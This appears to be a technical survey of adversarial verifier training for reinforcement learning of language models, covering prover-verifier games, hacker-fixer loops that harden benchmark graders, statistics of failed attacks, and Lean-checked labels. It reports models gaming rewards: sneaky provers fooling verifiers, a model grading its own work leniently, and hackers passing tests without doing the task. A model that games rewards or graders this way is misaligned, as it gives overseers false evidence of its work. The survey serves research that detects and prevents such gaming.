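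In the problem about Shawna's father, the correct answer is 45. If the problem is mislabeled with 75, the helpful prover earns reward for arguing that the father is 75. A clear solution that reaches 45 counts as a successful deception if it convinces the verifier. The verifier then learns to reject that solution in the next round, and further competition makes it better at rejecting the correct answer. As with other flawed rewards, random mistakes matter less than a mistake that recurs across a whole type of problem, as a model's own misconceptions would.

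Using one model as both generator and verifier can fail even faster. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow instructions by having it check its own responses against a list of requirements. The model could raise its reward by writing better responses or by judging them more leniently. Its measured reward rose, but its score on IFEval, which a program marks by fixed rules, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. In the terms of the original game, the verifier had not committed first, because every update to the generator also changed the verifier. Dash and colleagues stabilised training by penalising excessive approval and using examples with trusted labels.

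Another substitute for an outside label is to have the model answer a problem many times and treat the most common answer as correct. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) tracked training on such labels. The share of correct labels stayed at around 70%, while the share of correct *rewards* fell from about 95% to 80%.

The rewards start out more accurate than the labels because a wrong label can still give the right reward. Suppose ten attempts at a problem are all wrong, and four of them give the same answer, which becomes the label. The other six attempts still correctly get no reward. Training then makes the shared answer more common. Once all ten attempts agree on it, all ten rewards are wrong, and no disagreement remains to reveal the error.

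Pan and colleagues also provide the best evidence that outside labels aren't needed. They trained the same model as a verifier, labeling solutions that reached the most common answer as correct and those that reached the rarest answer as incorrect. Training skipped any problem where the verifier rejected the most common answer. This filter raised the share of correct labels from 75% to 88%, and average accuracy on four benchmarks was 4.7 to 5.9 percentage points higher than with voting alone. One model's accuracy in judging its own solutions to MATH-500 problems rose from 54.0% to 86.5%.

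The models in this experiment improved without being given any answers, but the method assumes that common answers are right more often than rare ones. This held for most of the training problems, so the verifier could learn general signs of good reasoning and use them to reject some common mistakes. About 12% of the labels were still wrong at the end. On those problems, training teaches the verifier to accept the model's mistake, and to reject the correct answer if it is the rarest one.

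## What happens when attacks stop succeeding?

If a prover-verifier game goes well, its attacker fails more and more often. OpenAI's sneaky provers, for example, needed longer training to fool the later verifiers. A run of failed attacks has three possible explanations:

- The verifier is robust and accepts almost no wrong outputs.
- The attacker is too weak to find the wrong outputs that the verifier would accept.
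- The attacker could find one but has made too few attempts. An attack that works once in 500 attempts has an 82% chance of failing 100 times in a row.

Failed attacks look the same whether the verifier is robust or the attacker is too weak to find its flaws. A developer who takes them as proof of robustness may stop adversarial training too early, then use the verifier to reward a stronger model that finds the flaws the attacker missed.

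### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose an attacker succeeds with probability s on each attempt, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − s)ⁿ. The highest success rate compatible with the failures, at 95% confidence, is the value of s that makes this chance 5%:

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when a drug trial records no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, while *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* favours a formula that allows other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

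| Failed attempts, with no success | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many outputs the verifier will judge. If a model in training writes 100,000 outputs and 1% of them are errors that the verifier accepts, training will reinforce 1,000 errors. The rate will also probably not stay at 1%.

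The bound applies only to the attacker that made the attempts, with the instructions and information it had. A different model, or the same model with a better prompt, has its own success rate. If the attacker was still learning, the bound applies to its average rate over the attempts, not its final rate. Attempts that repeat one idea count for less, so 300 attempts that try 30 ideas ten times each may be worth little more than 30. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises readers of drug trials to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects as well as how many patients they studied.

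### How the training signal fades

Rare successes also slow the attacker's own training. A group of attempts with equal rewards teaches it nothing, and Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such a group silent. For a group of G independent attempts with rewards of 0 or 1, the probability of silence is

s^G + (1 − s)^G

| Attack success rate | Silent groups, with eight attempts each |
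|---|---|
| 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 99% |

At a success rate of 1%, about 92% of groups have no group-relative advantage if every problem is equally easy to attack. Any variation in difficulty raises that share. If attacks work half the time on 2% of problems and never on the rest, the average is still 1%, but 98% of groups have no advantage. The advantage also disappears when every attempt in a group earns reward, which is how the outcome-only verifier that Arunkumar and colleagues tested stalled training.

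Silent groups are common in ordinary training too. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be silent on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a training run in which the share peaked at 85% and the model effectively stopped learning.

Larger groups help, but they take a lot of computation. At a success rate of 1%, a group needs 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of containing a success, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. DAPO instead discards groups whose attempts all get the same reward and samples more. At a 1% success rate, it would generate about 13 groups of eight for each one it could use.

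*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends recording the share of silent groups from the first step, because training can stop while other measurements look normal. In an adversarial scheme, a high share shows that the attacker has stopped learning, but not why the attacks failed.

### When false confirmations outnumber real attacks

The calculation so far assumes that someone knows which attacks succeeded. Often a second model, the judge, decides whether an output that fooled the verifier was really wrong. Suppose the judge confirms a real success with probability d and a failed attack with probability f. Out of all attempts, a share sd are real successes that the judge confirms, and a share (1 − s)f are failures that it confirms by mistake. The real share of confirmed attacks is therefore

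sd / (sd + (1 − s)f)

The table uses a fairly good judge, with d = 0.9 and f = 0.02, and 10,000 attempts.

| Real success rate | Real attacks confirmed | Failed attacks confirmed | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 160 | 92% |
| 2% | 180 | 196 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 200 | 4% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, but its false confirmations come to outnumber real successes because failed attacks become more common. The measured success rate stops falling at about 2%, however robust the verifier becomes. At a real success rate of 0.1%, false confirmations also reduce the share of silent groups from 99% to 84%, which makes training look more active than it is.

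In most of the groups that still provide a training signal, the reward then goes to a correct output. If the only confirmed attack in a group is a false confirmation, that output gets the maximum advantage, so the attacker learns to write correct outputs that the judge mistakes for errors. If the verifier trains on the confirmed attacks as examples of wrong outputs, about 96% of its new examples are mislabeled, and it learns to reject correct work.

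Random mistakes do less harm than these figures suggest. Of the judge's verdicts on all attempts, only about 2% are wrong, so a verifier that trained on every verdict would see mostly correct labels. The attacker, too, still learns in the right direction as long as d is greater than f. In the model of Rad and colleagues, its speed of learning is proportional to

(d − f) × s²(1 − s)² / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. By this formula, the judge in the table slows the attacker to 89% of the speed it would have with perfect labels when s is 20%, and to 19% when s is 0.1%.

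But judges' mistakes aren't random, and they change as the models improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the share of wrong answers that a verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. The same verifier rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. If all of an attacker's failures were correct answers to problems in the hardest quarter, f would be 0.49. With d still at 0.9 and a success rate of 2%, only 3.6% of confirmed attacks would then be real.

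An attacker can also learn to exploit a consistent mistake by the judge. The model trained by Egashira and colleagues ignored a flaw that worked only half the time. But an attacker that really succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has no better source of reward, so even an unreliable flaw would probably be worth exploiting.

Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes. If two independent judges must both confirm an attack, d becomes 0.81 and f becomes 0.0004, and the share of confirmed attacks that are real rises from 4% to 67% at a 0.1% success rate. Meta-verification relies on the same effect. However, Gupta and Joshi report that the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that the nine were equivalent to about two independent votes.

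### Paying only for established failures

If the attacker earns reward only when an exact checker establishes that the output is wrong, f is zero and every confirmed attack is real, whatever the success rate. Establishing this requires a counterexample, a complete search or a checked proof of the negation. A rejected proof is not enough, unless the verifier's task was to judge that particular formal proof.

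Counterexamples are often easy to check by program. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), each theorem has its own checking program. One of the researchers independently judged 177 of a model's proposed counterexamples, confirming 99 of the 101 (98%) that the programs had accepted and agreeing with 74 of the 76 rejections. The audit traced none of the four disagreements to a faulty program.

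Programming offers another source of exact evidence. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes checks, such as unit tests, that can show a solution is wrong but not that it is right. An attacker can still use them, because it only has to show that an output is wrong.

Exact rewards don't solve the problem of silent groups, in which no attempt earns a reward, and may make it worse. If a checker can confirm only 30% of real failures, an attacker with a success rate of 0.1% earns a reward on average three times in 10,000 attempts, and about 99.8% of groups of eight are silent. The attacker may also concentrate on the kinds of error that the checker can confirm.

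### How hacker-fixer loops stop

Two projects in 2026 had to decide when to stop searching for attacks on test programs. These verifiers follow fixed rules, but a model can sometimes satisfy the rules without doing the task. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, used three models in a repeated cycle:

1. A hacker tries to earn full reward without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts and sees summaries of its earlier failures.
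2. If an attack works, a fixer changes the verifier to block it.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. The change takes effect only if the solver passes.

The loop marks a task robust when all three attacks in a round fail. It also does so when the fixer classifies a successful attack as an honest solution three times in a row, so the label can depend on the fixer's judgement rather than on failed attacks. If neither happens within ten rounds, the loop ends.

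*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a later version of the loop with up to 15 rounds. It also stops after three failed attacks, but only if the fixer has made at least one successful repair and no earlier attack on the current verifier has earned the target reward. The second condition prevents three late failures from overriding an earlier success. Repeated honest solutions also end the loop, but the result is labeled "legitimate".

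Even if the three failed attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 63%. Zhong and colleagues tested what the label meant on KernelBench, which rewards models for making programs for graphics chips run faster. They ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer, then had two stronger models attack one of the resulting verifiers. Each model made 49 attempts without seeing the verifier's code. In some loops the hacker could read the verifier's code, and in some the fixers working on different tasks shared their repairs.

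| Loop | Declared robust | Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeds | Claude Opus 4.7 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | – | 76% | 61% |
| Code hidden, repairs not shared | Round 2 | 20% | 61% |
| Code hidden, repairs shared | Round 5 | 0% | 6% |
| Code visible, repairs not shared | Round 8 | 0% | 0% |
| Code visible, repairs shared | Never | 0% | 0% |

The verifier that was declared robust soonest gave no protection against Opus. In the last row, the hacker was still finding new attacks when the researchers stopped the run, although every attack by the stronger models had failed since round 8. Attacks may stop early because the hacker is weak, and they may keep succeeding because the hacker finds ones that less informed models would miss.

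Zhong and colleagues recommend hiding the code from the hacker again for the last rounds, since a model in training would not normally see it. The hacker that fails in those rounds then has less information than the one that prompted most of the repairs, so the label covers only attackers who can't see the code.

### Why a solver has to confirm each repair

A verifier that rejects everything is immune to attack, and nothing prevents a fixer that responds only to attacks from producing one. A similar failure happened by accident in the KernelBench loop, where the researchers had replaced the solver with one fixed reference solution to save time. The fixer blocked a standard method of submitting code, and the check didn't detect the problem because the reference solution didn't use that method. The final verifier stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution from both stronger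 models.

Zhong and colleagues then had the fixer relax two of its restrictions. Honest pass rates rose to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Opus, and the attacks still failed. An earlier version of the verifier had blocked all of Gemini's unaided attacks in round 5 by rejecting almost everything. After the same changes, 61% of those attacks succeeded.

The full loop, with a model as solver, preserved more of the honest solutions on Terminal Bench, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands. Even there, the honest pass rate fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. A single success by the solver shows only that at least one honest solution still works.

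Zeng and colleagues therefore added two more checks. A reviewer looks for changes that alter the task, and every repair must accept a collection of known honest solutions. On their selection of Terminal Bench tasks, Opus 5's honest success rate was 93.1% before hardening and 91.2% after. Without any validation, it fell to 71.2%, while attackers who could read the code had a success rate only 5.6 percentage points lower than with validation. The fresh solver was still useful, because one repair accepted all 11 stored solutions and then rejected a new one that used an extra file.

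### How the hardened verifiers fare against stronger attackers

Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra to harden verifiers, then tested the verifiers with three stronger models. The table shows Claude Opus 5's success rates per attempt before and after hardening. SETA is a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks.

| Tasks | Attacks without the verifier's code | Attacks with the code | Honest solutions |
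|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench (102) | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
| KernelBench (53) | 93.1% → 0.0% | 98.1% → 81.1% | 98.7% → 98.1% |
| SETA (155) | 90.1% → 35.1% | 98.9% → 74.2% | 95.3% → 90.3% |

The KernelBench results show that the statistical bound applies only to attackers with the same access as those tested. Opus failed in all 159 attempts without the code, which puts its average success rate under that condition below 1.9% with 95% confidence. When it could read the code, it succeeded in 81.1% of attempts against the same verifiers. GPT-5.6-Sol also had no successes without the code and succeeded 62.9% of the time with it. The verifiers had weaknesses in both conditions, but attackers without the code lacked the information to find them.

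The average also hides differences between tasks. Across all three collections, Opus had beaten 295 tasks without seeing the code. After hardening, it failed all three attempts on 201 of them. Three failures are weak evidence about any one task, but successful attacks clearly fell overall.

In one KernelBench task, the fixer made five successful repairs, the next three attacks failed, and the loop labeled the verifier robust. Opus then found another attack. Zeng and colleagues say that "robust" describes the empirical result at which the loop stopped and does not guarantee security.

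More rounds of repair continued to help, with diminishing returns. On Terminal Bench, Opus's success rate with access to the code was 96.1% after an initial step that isolated the verifier. It fell to 76.8% after two rounds of repair, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after 15. Zhong and colleagues found similar results on their own selection of Terminal Bench tasks, where hardening reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 39.2% to 16.7%. When they gave the model descriptions of known attacks devised by people, hardening reduced its success rate only from 50% to 39%.

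### How many mistakes a corrected verifier can make

The hacker-fixer loops give no limit on how many weaknesses remain. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) proves such limits for a verifier that someone corrects as it works. Each round, the verifier judges a chain of reasoning and then learns where the first faulty step is, if there is one. The opponent can choose any sequence of problems and arguments. The proof assumes that the corrections are always right and that a known set of n candidate verifiers contains a perfect one.

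One strategy is to follow the majority of the candidates that have made no mistakes so far. Whenever the majority is wrong, the correction eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates. The perfect candidate always survives, so starting with n candidates, the strategy makes at most log₂ n mistakes. With about a million candidates, the limit is 20.

A verifier that must never accept an error can accept a step only if every remaining candidate accepts it. When it wrongly rejects a correct step, the correction may eliminate only one candidate, so a verifier that starts with n candidates can make up to n − 1 mistakes, all of them wrongful rejections. Balcan and colleagues show that this limit is unavoidable for some sets of candidates.

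Allowing a few accepted errors reduces the total sharply. If the verifier may accept at most k errors, the total number of mistakes is at most the largest m for which

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k + 1) ≤ n

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m. For n = 1,048,576, or 2²⁰, this gives:

| Accepted errors allowed | Most mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 1,447 |
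| 2 | 184 |
| 19 or more | 20 |

Some sets of candidates are easier to learn than the table suggests. For certain puzzles whose rules allow or forbid each move, a verifier can learn the rules with at most log₂ n mistakes and never accept an error.

Under these assumptions, attacks must eventually stop succeeding. But the theorem limits only how many mistakes the verifier makes, not when it makes them. An opponent can present a thousand easy arguments and then one that the verifier gets wrong, so a long run of failed attacks doesn't show that the last mistake has already happened.

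The limits also depend on exact corrections. The majority strategy eliminates every candidate that disagrees with a correction, so a single false correction can eliminate the perfect verifier. With the fallible judge described earlier, late corrections would be especially likely to do this, because by then most of the attacks it confirmed would be false. Real learned verifiers aren't chosen from a finite list that contains a perfect candidate, so the numbers in the table can't predict how long their training will take.

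### Which remedies help

A stronger or fresh attacker tests whether the old one was too weak, and better information can matter as much as a stronger model. Zeng and colleagues tested Opus with access to the verifier's code after hardening. It succeeded 91.2% of the time when the hacker used in hardening could not read the code, compared with 63.1% when it could. Zhong and colleagues argue that an attacker from the same generation as the model in training should suffice, because the two are likely to find similar weaknesses. This is reasonable at the start of training, but training changes which attacks a model tries, and the human-devised attacks on Terminal Bench show that a weakness can remain after models struggle to find it. Any bound from a new attacker also applies only to that attacker.

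Fresh attacks after every repair are more useful than a large collection made in advance. Zeng and colleagues compared their loop with a single repair based on up to 15 successful attacks. With the same kind of validation, Opus's success rate with the code was 83.3% after the single repair and 63.1% after the loop. Part of the difference may come from computing power, since the single repair used about a sixth as much.

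Balcan and colleagues give a theoretical reason to correct a verifier on the situations its own decisions create. A wrongful rejection can lead the model writing the arguments to try something it otherwise wouldn't. Examples collected with a perfect verifier contain no wrongful rejections, so they don't show what the model tries after one. For some sets of candidate verifiers, a verifier learned from m such examples either has a high rate of wrongful rejections or accepts errors at a rate of at least about v/m, where v measures how varied the set is. With interactive corrections, the rate of accepted errors is about 1/m, apart from logarithmic factors.

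Replaying earlier attacks during training keeps a verifier able to reject them. It also supplies wrong outputs when the current attacker finds none, but it doesn't test for new weaknesses. After Zeng and colleagues isolated the Terminal Bench verifiers, GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded in 3.9% of attempts with a list of known attacks and 19.9% without one. A developer who tested only the known attacks would have greatly overestimated the verifiers' robustness. The stored attacks also need reliable labels, because if a judge wrongly confirmed an attack, the verifier trains on that error each time the example is replayed.

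*Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows that wrong answers accepted by the verifier can't be identified from the training record alone, so finding them requires outside information. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) tests the effect of supplying that information through exact spot checks during an attack. On each of 40 tasks, a search program made small changes to candidate programs for 250 steps, always keeping the version that the verifier scored highest. With a fixed learned verifier, the programs' true score levelled off at 0.178. When exact results were used to correct the verifier in every round, the true score reached 0.297 and was still rising. With a sound verifier, it reached 0.869.

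The corrections changed the verifier from overrating the attacker's programs by 0.037 to underrating them by 0.101. Underrating is safer, but it can mean rejecting good programs. The remaining gap between this verifier and the sound one shows that accurate labels can't make up for a verifier too simple to learn the task.

Random spot checks have an advantage over attacks because they can bound the error rate without depending on an attacker's skill. If an exact checker examines 300 randomly chosen outputs that the verifier accepted and finds no errors, then at most about 1% of such outputs are wrong, with 95% confidence. The bound applies only to the model's current outputs, so the checks have to continue as the model changes during training. It also requires a checker that can settle each case either way.

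### What would show that no attack exists

"No attack exists" means that every output the verifier accepts is correct. A single accepted error would disprove this, but failed attacks cannot prove it, however many there are, because the verifier may still accept a wrong output that no attack has tried.

Checking every possible output can prove that no successful attacks remain, if the set of outputs is small enough. In the access-control task of Arunkumar and colleagues, each policy has about 127 million possible combinations of a request and a set of cited features. A program could compare a flawed verifier's score with the exact score for every combination and list all the cases where the verifier is too generous. This would cover the cited features but not the wording of the explanations, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 tokens, far too many to try.

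A proof based on the verifier's rules can cover all the outputs at once. Suppose a model claims that 8,051 is 83 × 97, and the verifier multiplies the factors and accepts only if the product matches. As long as the verifier multiplies correctly, any factorisation it accepts must be right. A learned verifier of prose has no such simple rule, and proving it sound would also require a formal definition of a correct argument.

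Sometimes we can prove that an attack exists. Zhong and colleagues describe a task in which a model must securely erase a file, but the verifier can't see the underlying storage. Secure erasure and ordinary deletion leave identical evidence, so any verifier that accepts the honest solution must also accept the dishonest one.

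## How can exact checks correct a verifier that reads ordinary language?

Lean checks only proofs written in its formal language, so it cannot directly test a learned verifier's verdict on a proof written in English. It can help if each piece of prose has a formal counterpart. *LeanPRM* pairs every sentence of a proof with Lean code, uses Lean's results to label the sentences, and trains a verifier that takes only the prose as input.

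### How LeanPRM labels a proof

The researchers began with about 17,800 theorems that already had Lean statements, mostly in algebra, inequalities and number theory. For each theorem, the method has four steps:

1. A language model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, writes a numbered proof. Each step contains a sentence of ordinary mathematics and the Lean code that carries it out.
2. Lean runs the code and reports the first step that fails.
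3. A second model reads the proof and the error message and decides whether the failure lies in the mathematics or only in the code. It may repair faulty syntax once, without changing the mathematics. If the proof passed, it checks that the sentences match the code.
4. Steps before the first failure get the label "correct". The failing step and all later ones get the label "incorrect".

The first model sees the theorem but not Lean's output, because with feedback it would repair its mistakes or give up, and the verifier needs real mistakes to learn from. Blind generation also produces fewer incorrect proofs with wording that reveals the error at the failing step, such as "does not follow". These made up 55.2% of incorrect proofs under an earlier "joint" procedure but only 2.3% under the blind one, and the researchers removed that 2.3%.

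Two proofs show why the third step matters. One theorem states that for every k ≥ 2 and every N, some n greater than N divides the sum of the k-th powers of its divisors. The model tried n = 1, which cannot exceed an arbitrary N, so Lean rejected the proof because of a mathematical error. Another theorem states that if d divides n, then 2^d − 1 divides 2^n − 1. The model correctly used the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m, but cited the library's version of it in a form that Lean did not accept. Labeling that step "incorrect" would teach a verifier to reject sound mathematics.

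The finished collection has 10,634 proofs, of which 4,264 contain an error. All 152,005 steps in the collection have labels, none written by a person.

### The verifier's reward

The verifier reads the theorem and the sentences, reasons about them, labels each step and gives a verdict on the whole proof. If the proof contains an error, the reward is:

reward = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × V

R_c is the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct, and R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. V is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. If the proof has no error, a single term replaces R_c × R_i. This term is 1 if the verifier accepts every step and 0 if it rejects any.

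The paper's worked case is a six-step proof in which steps 5 and 6 are incorrect. If the verifier flags only step 6, R_c is 1, R_i is 1/2 and the verdict is right, so the reward is 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65. The same formula gives the other rows of this table:

| Steps the verifier flags | R_c | R_i | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 6 only | 1 | 1/2 | 0.65 |
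| All six | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

Because the formula multiplies the two shares, a verifier gains little by giving every step the same label.

### How accurate the labels are

To audit the labels, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 check 99 proofs without seeing how they were labeled. The proofs came from the collection before the final filtering. Claude disputed the label on only 1 of the 52 proofs labeled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labeled incorrect.

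A second audit examined 30 flagged steps from each of six error classes. Four of these classes cover problems in the Lean code, such as a rewrite in the wrong direction, and the judge found that 77% to 93% of the flagged steps in these classes were sound. The researchers therefore removed every proof whose first failure fell into one of the four classes, which made up more than a third of the incorrect proofs.

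The other two classes, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds, are the largest mathematical ones. In each, the judge found 13 of the 30 flagged steps sound. With samples this small, the true share of sound steps could be anywhere from about 27% to 61%. These classes stayed in the training data, where they make up roughly half of the remaining errors. The researchers think that most of the disputed steps are mathematically correct but their Lean code failed, and that the second model mistook this failure for a mathematical error. The judge may also have missed some real errors.

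Most of the mistaken labels mark correct proofs as wrong, because a failure in Lean can have several causes and a fallible model has to tell them apart. A verifier trained on these labels will therefore tend to be too strict, though MiniMax preferred a strict verifier to a lenient one.

### What training on Lean's labels achieved

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, for 500 updates on Lean's labels. For comparison, they gave the same model the same amount of training on PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human labels for steps in mathematical solutions. The benchmarks use different measures, so scores can be compared only within a row.

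| Benchmark | No training | Human labels | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |

The first row gives the percentage of 200 held-out proofs on which the verifier labeled every step correctly. LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same process as the training data, so the other four benchmarks are better evidence that the skill transfers. By contrast, training the model to solve problems raised its accuracy on new problems from 30.0% to 47.5% but left its LeanPRM-Bench score at 48.3.

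Human labels gave better results on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. The researchers attribute most of the gap to a difference in conventions. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid, while LeanPRM counts the first unjustified step as an error. In a related, longer training run, the number of errors that the verifier flagged too early on ProcessBench rose from 158 to 379. This fits the researchers' explanation, but it would also fit a verifier that had learned from sound steps mislabeled as errors. Someone would have to inspect the early flags to distinguish the two explanations.

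The comparison does not isolate the value of Lean, because PRM800K contains short solutions while LeanPRM contains proofs. The researchers also did not train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a language model. The practical gain was modest. When the verifier trained on LeanPRM chose among 16 proofs of an olympiad problem, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the verifier trained on human labels and 32.4% for a random choice. Claude Fable 5.1, without special training, scored 85.4 on IMO-GradingBench.

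All these tests used fixed proofs. A model trained against the verifier could search for wrong steps that the verifier accepts. The researchers leave using the verifier as a reward to future work.

### JURY-RL: votes propose an answer and Lean decides the reward

An exact check can also enter training directly, without first teaching a verifier. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, start from majority voting but, because it reinforces popular mistakes, let the vote only nominate an answer:

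1. The model in training writes eight solutions to a problem in ordinary language, and the most common final answer becomes the candidate.
2. A translation model writes up to eight Lean statements saying that the candidate answers the problem, and another model picks one that matches the original wording.
3. A prover makes up to 16 attempts to prove the statement, and Lean checks each one.
4. If Lean accepts a proof, every solution with the candidate answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

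Checking only one answer per problem saves time, and checking the two or three most common answers did not improve accuracy. Early in training, Lean still raised the time per update from about 100 seconds to 300. That time then falls because the system stores each verdict and reuses it when the same answer comes up again.

Lean checks proofs exactly, but the translations into Lean can contain errors. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers the Lean system passed were right, compared with 75.9% for a language model acting as judge. But the Lean system passed fewer of the right answers, 88.0% compared with the judge's 96.1%.

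For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of candidates with a proof rose from 53.0% to 70.7% during training, and the share that were right rose from 50.9% to 67.9%. If the 84.5% figure held throughout, 100 problems would divide roughly like this:

| Most common answer | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with a proof | 45 | 60 |
| Wrong, with a proof | 8 | 11 |
| Right, without a proof | 6 | 8 |
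| Wrong, without a proof | 41 | 21 |

By this estimate, accepted errors did not become less common. If a stored verdict wrongly accepts an answer, it also rewards that answer every time, so training can exploit the mistake. As with other checks of the final answer, a response with faulty reasoning can still get full marks.

### When Lean finds no proof

If no proof is found, the candidate may be wrong, or the translation or the search may have failed. In that case, Chen and colleagues use a fallback called ResZero, which sets the candidate aside and compares the remaining solutions with one another. Rewarding the candidate anyway would bring back majority voting, and giving every solution zero would provide no training signal.

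Let α be the share of solutions that gave the candidate answer. For each remaining solution i, let z_i be the share of the *other* remaining solutions that agree with it, and let z̄ be the average of these values. With a small penalty weight w, the rewards are:

remaining solution: α(z_i − z̄) + wα²

solution with the candidate answer: −wα + wα²

The rewards in a group always add up to zero. Suppose four of eight solutions answer A, three answer B and one answers C, and Lean finds no proof for A. Then α is 0.5, z is 2/3 for each B and 0 for C, and z̄ is 0.5. With w = 0.01, the value in the main experiments, the results are:

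| Answer | Solutions | Reward | Group-relative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the candidate | 4 | −0.003 | −0.02 |
| B | 3 | +0.086 | +0.84 |
| C | 1 | −0.248 | −2.42 |

The candidate loses very little, which limits the damage if it was right. Most of the signal favours the runner-up, B, though nothing has shown that B is correct. B is often another mistake, because when the most common answer was wrong, 78% to 85% of groups contained no right answer. But if B becomes the most common answer, it will need a proof to earn the full reward. A lone right answer does worst, because the formula penalises it for having no support.

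Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, programming and general skills.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Language model as judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| Known answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
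| Lean, with ResZero | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Lean, with zero reward if no proof | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Lean, with majority vote if no proof | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |

JURY-RL matched training on known answers without using any. It also avoided the collapse that some methods without labels suffered after an initial improvement.

The last row is a reason to doubt the smaller differences. In that version, the most common answer gets a reward of 1 whether or not Lean finds a proof, so the rewards should be identical to those of plain majority voting. Yet two of the models score 4.4 and 7.3 points lower. Either the code differs from the description or the results vary greatly between runs. In either case, ResZero's advantage of 0.7 to 1.9 points over a zero reward is weak evidence that the fallback itself helps.

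### What a better verifier is worth

Checking takes time, so a developer needs to know how much a verifier's mistakes matter. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* derives an answer for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N candidates and the verifier picks the one it scores highest.

Let G be a candidate's true quality and P the verifier's score, both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Assume that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The true quality then splits into a part that the score predicts and an independent part Z:

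G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

The verifier chooses by P alone, and Z is independent of P, so the chosen candidate's Z is 0 on average. Only the first part remains:

expected quality of the choice = ρ × expected highest score ≈ ρ√(2 ln N)

The approximation holds for large N. For ρ = 0.5, the verifier achieves half the improvement that a perfect one would. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so with 16 candidates a perfect verifier gains 1.77 standard deviations and this one gains about 0.88. In a simulation with 4,096 candidates, this verifier achieved 50.2% of the perfect verifier's improvement.

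More candidates can make up for a weaker verifier, but at a steep price. Setting ρ√(2 ln N′) equal to √(2 ln N) gives the number N′ that the weaker verifier needs:

N′ = N^(1/ρ²)

With ρ = 0.5, this is N⁴, so matching a perfect verifier's choice from 16 candidates would take 65,536.

### Which predictions failed

The researchers recorded ten predictions before repeating their experiments on a larger scale. Five held, one held in part and three failed. The test for the remaining prediction was invalid because it would have shown a decline even if the results had risen steadily.

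The formula for N′ failed at realistic sizes. With ρ = 0.5 and 4 to 16 candidates, it overstated the number needed by a factor of 8 to 24. For example, it gave 65,536 as the number needed to match a perfect choice from 16 candidates, when about 2,700 were enough. Solving the equation with the exact expected maximum instead of the large-N approximation gave results within 3.4% of the simulated figures.

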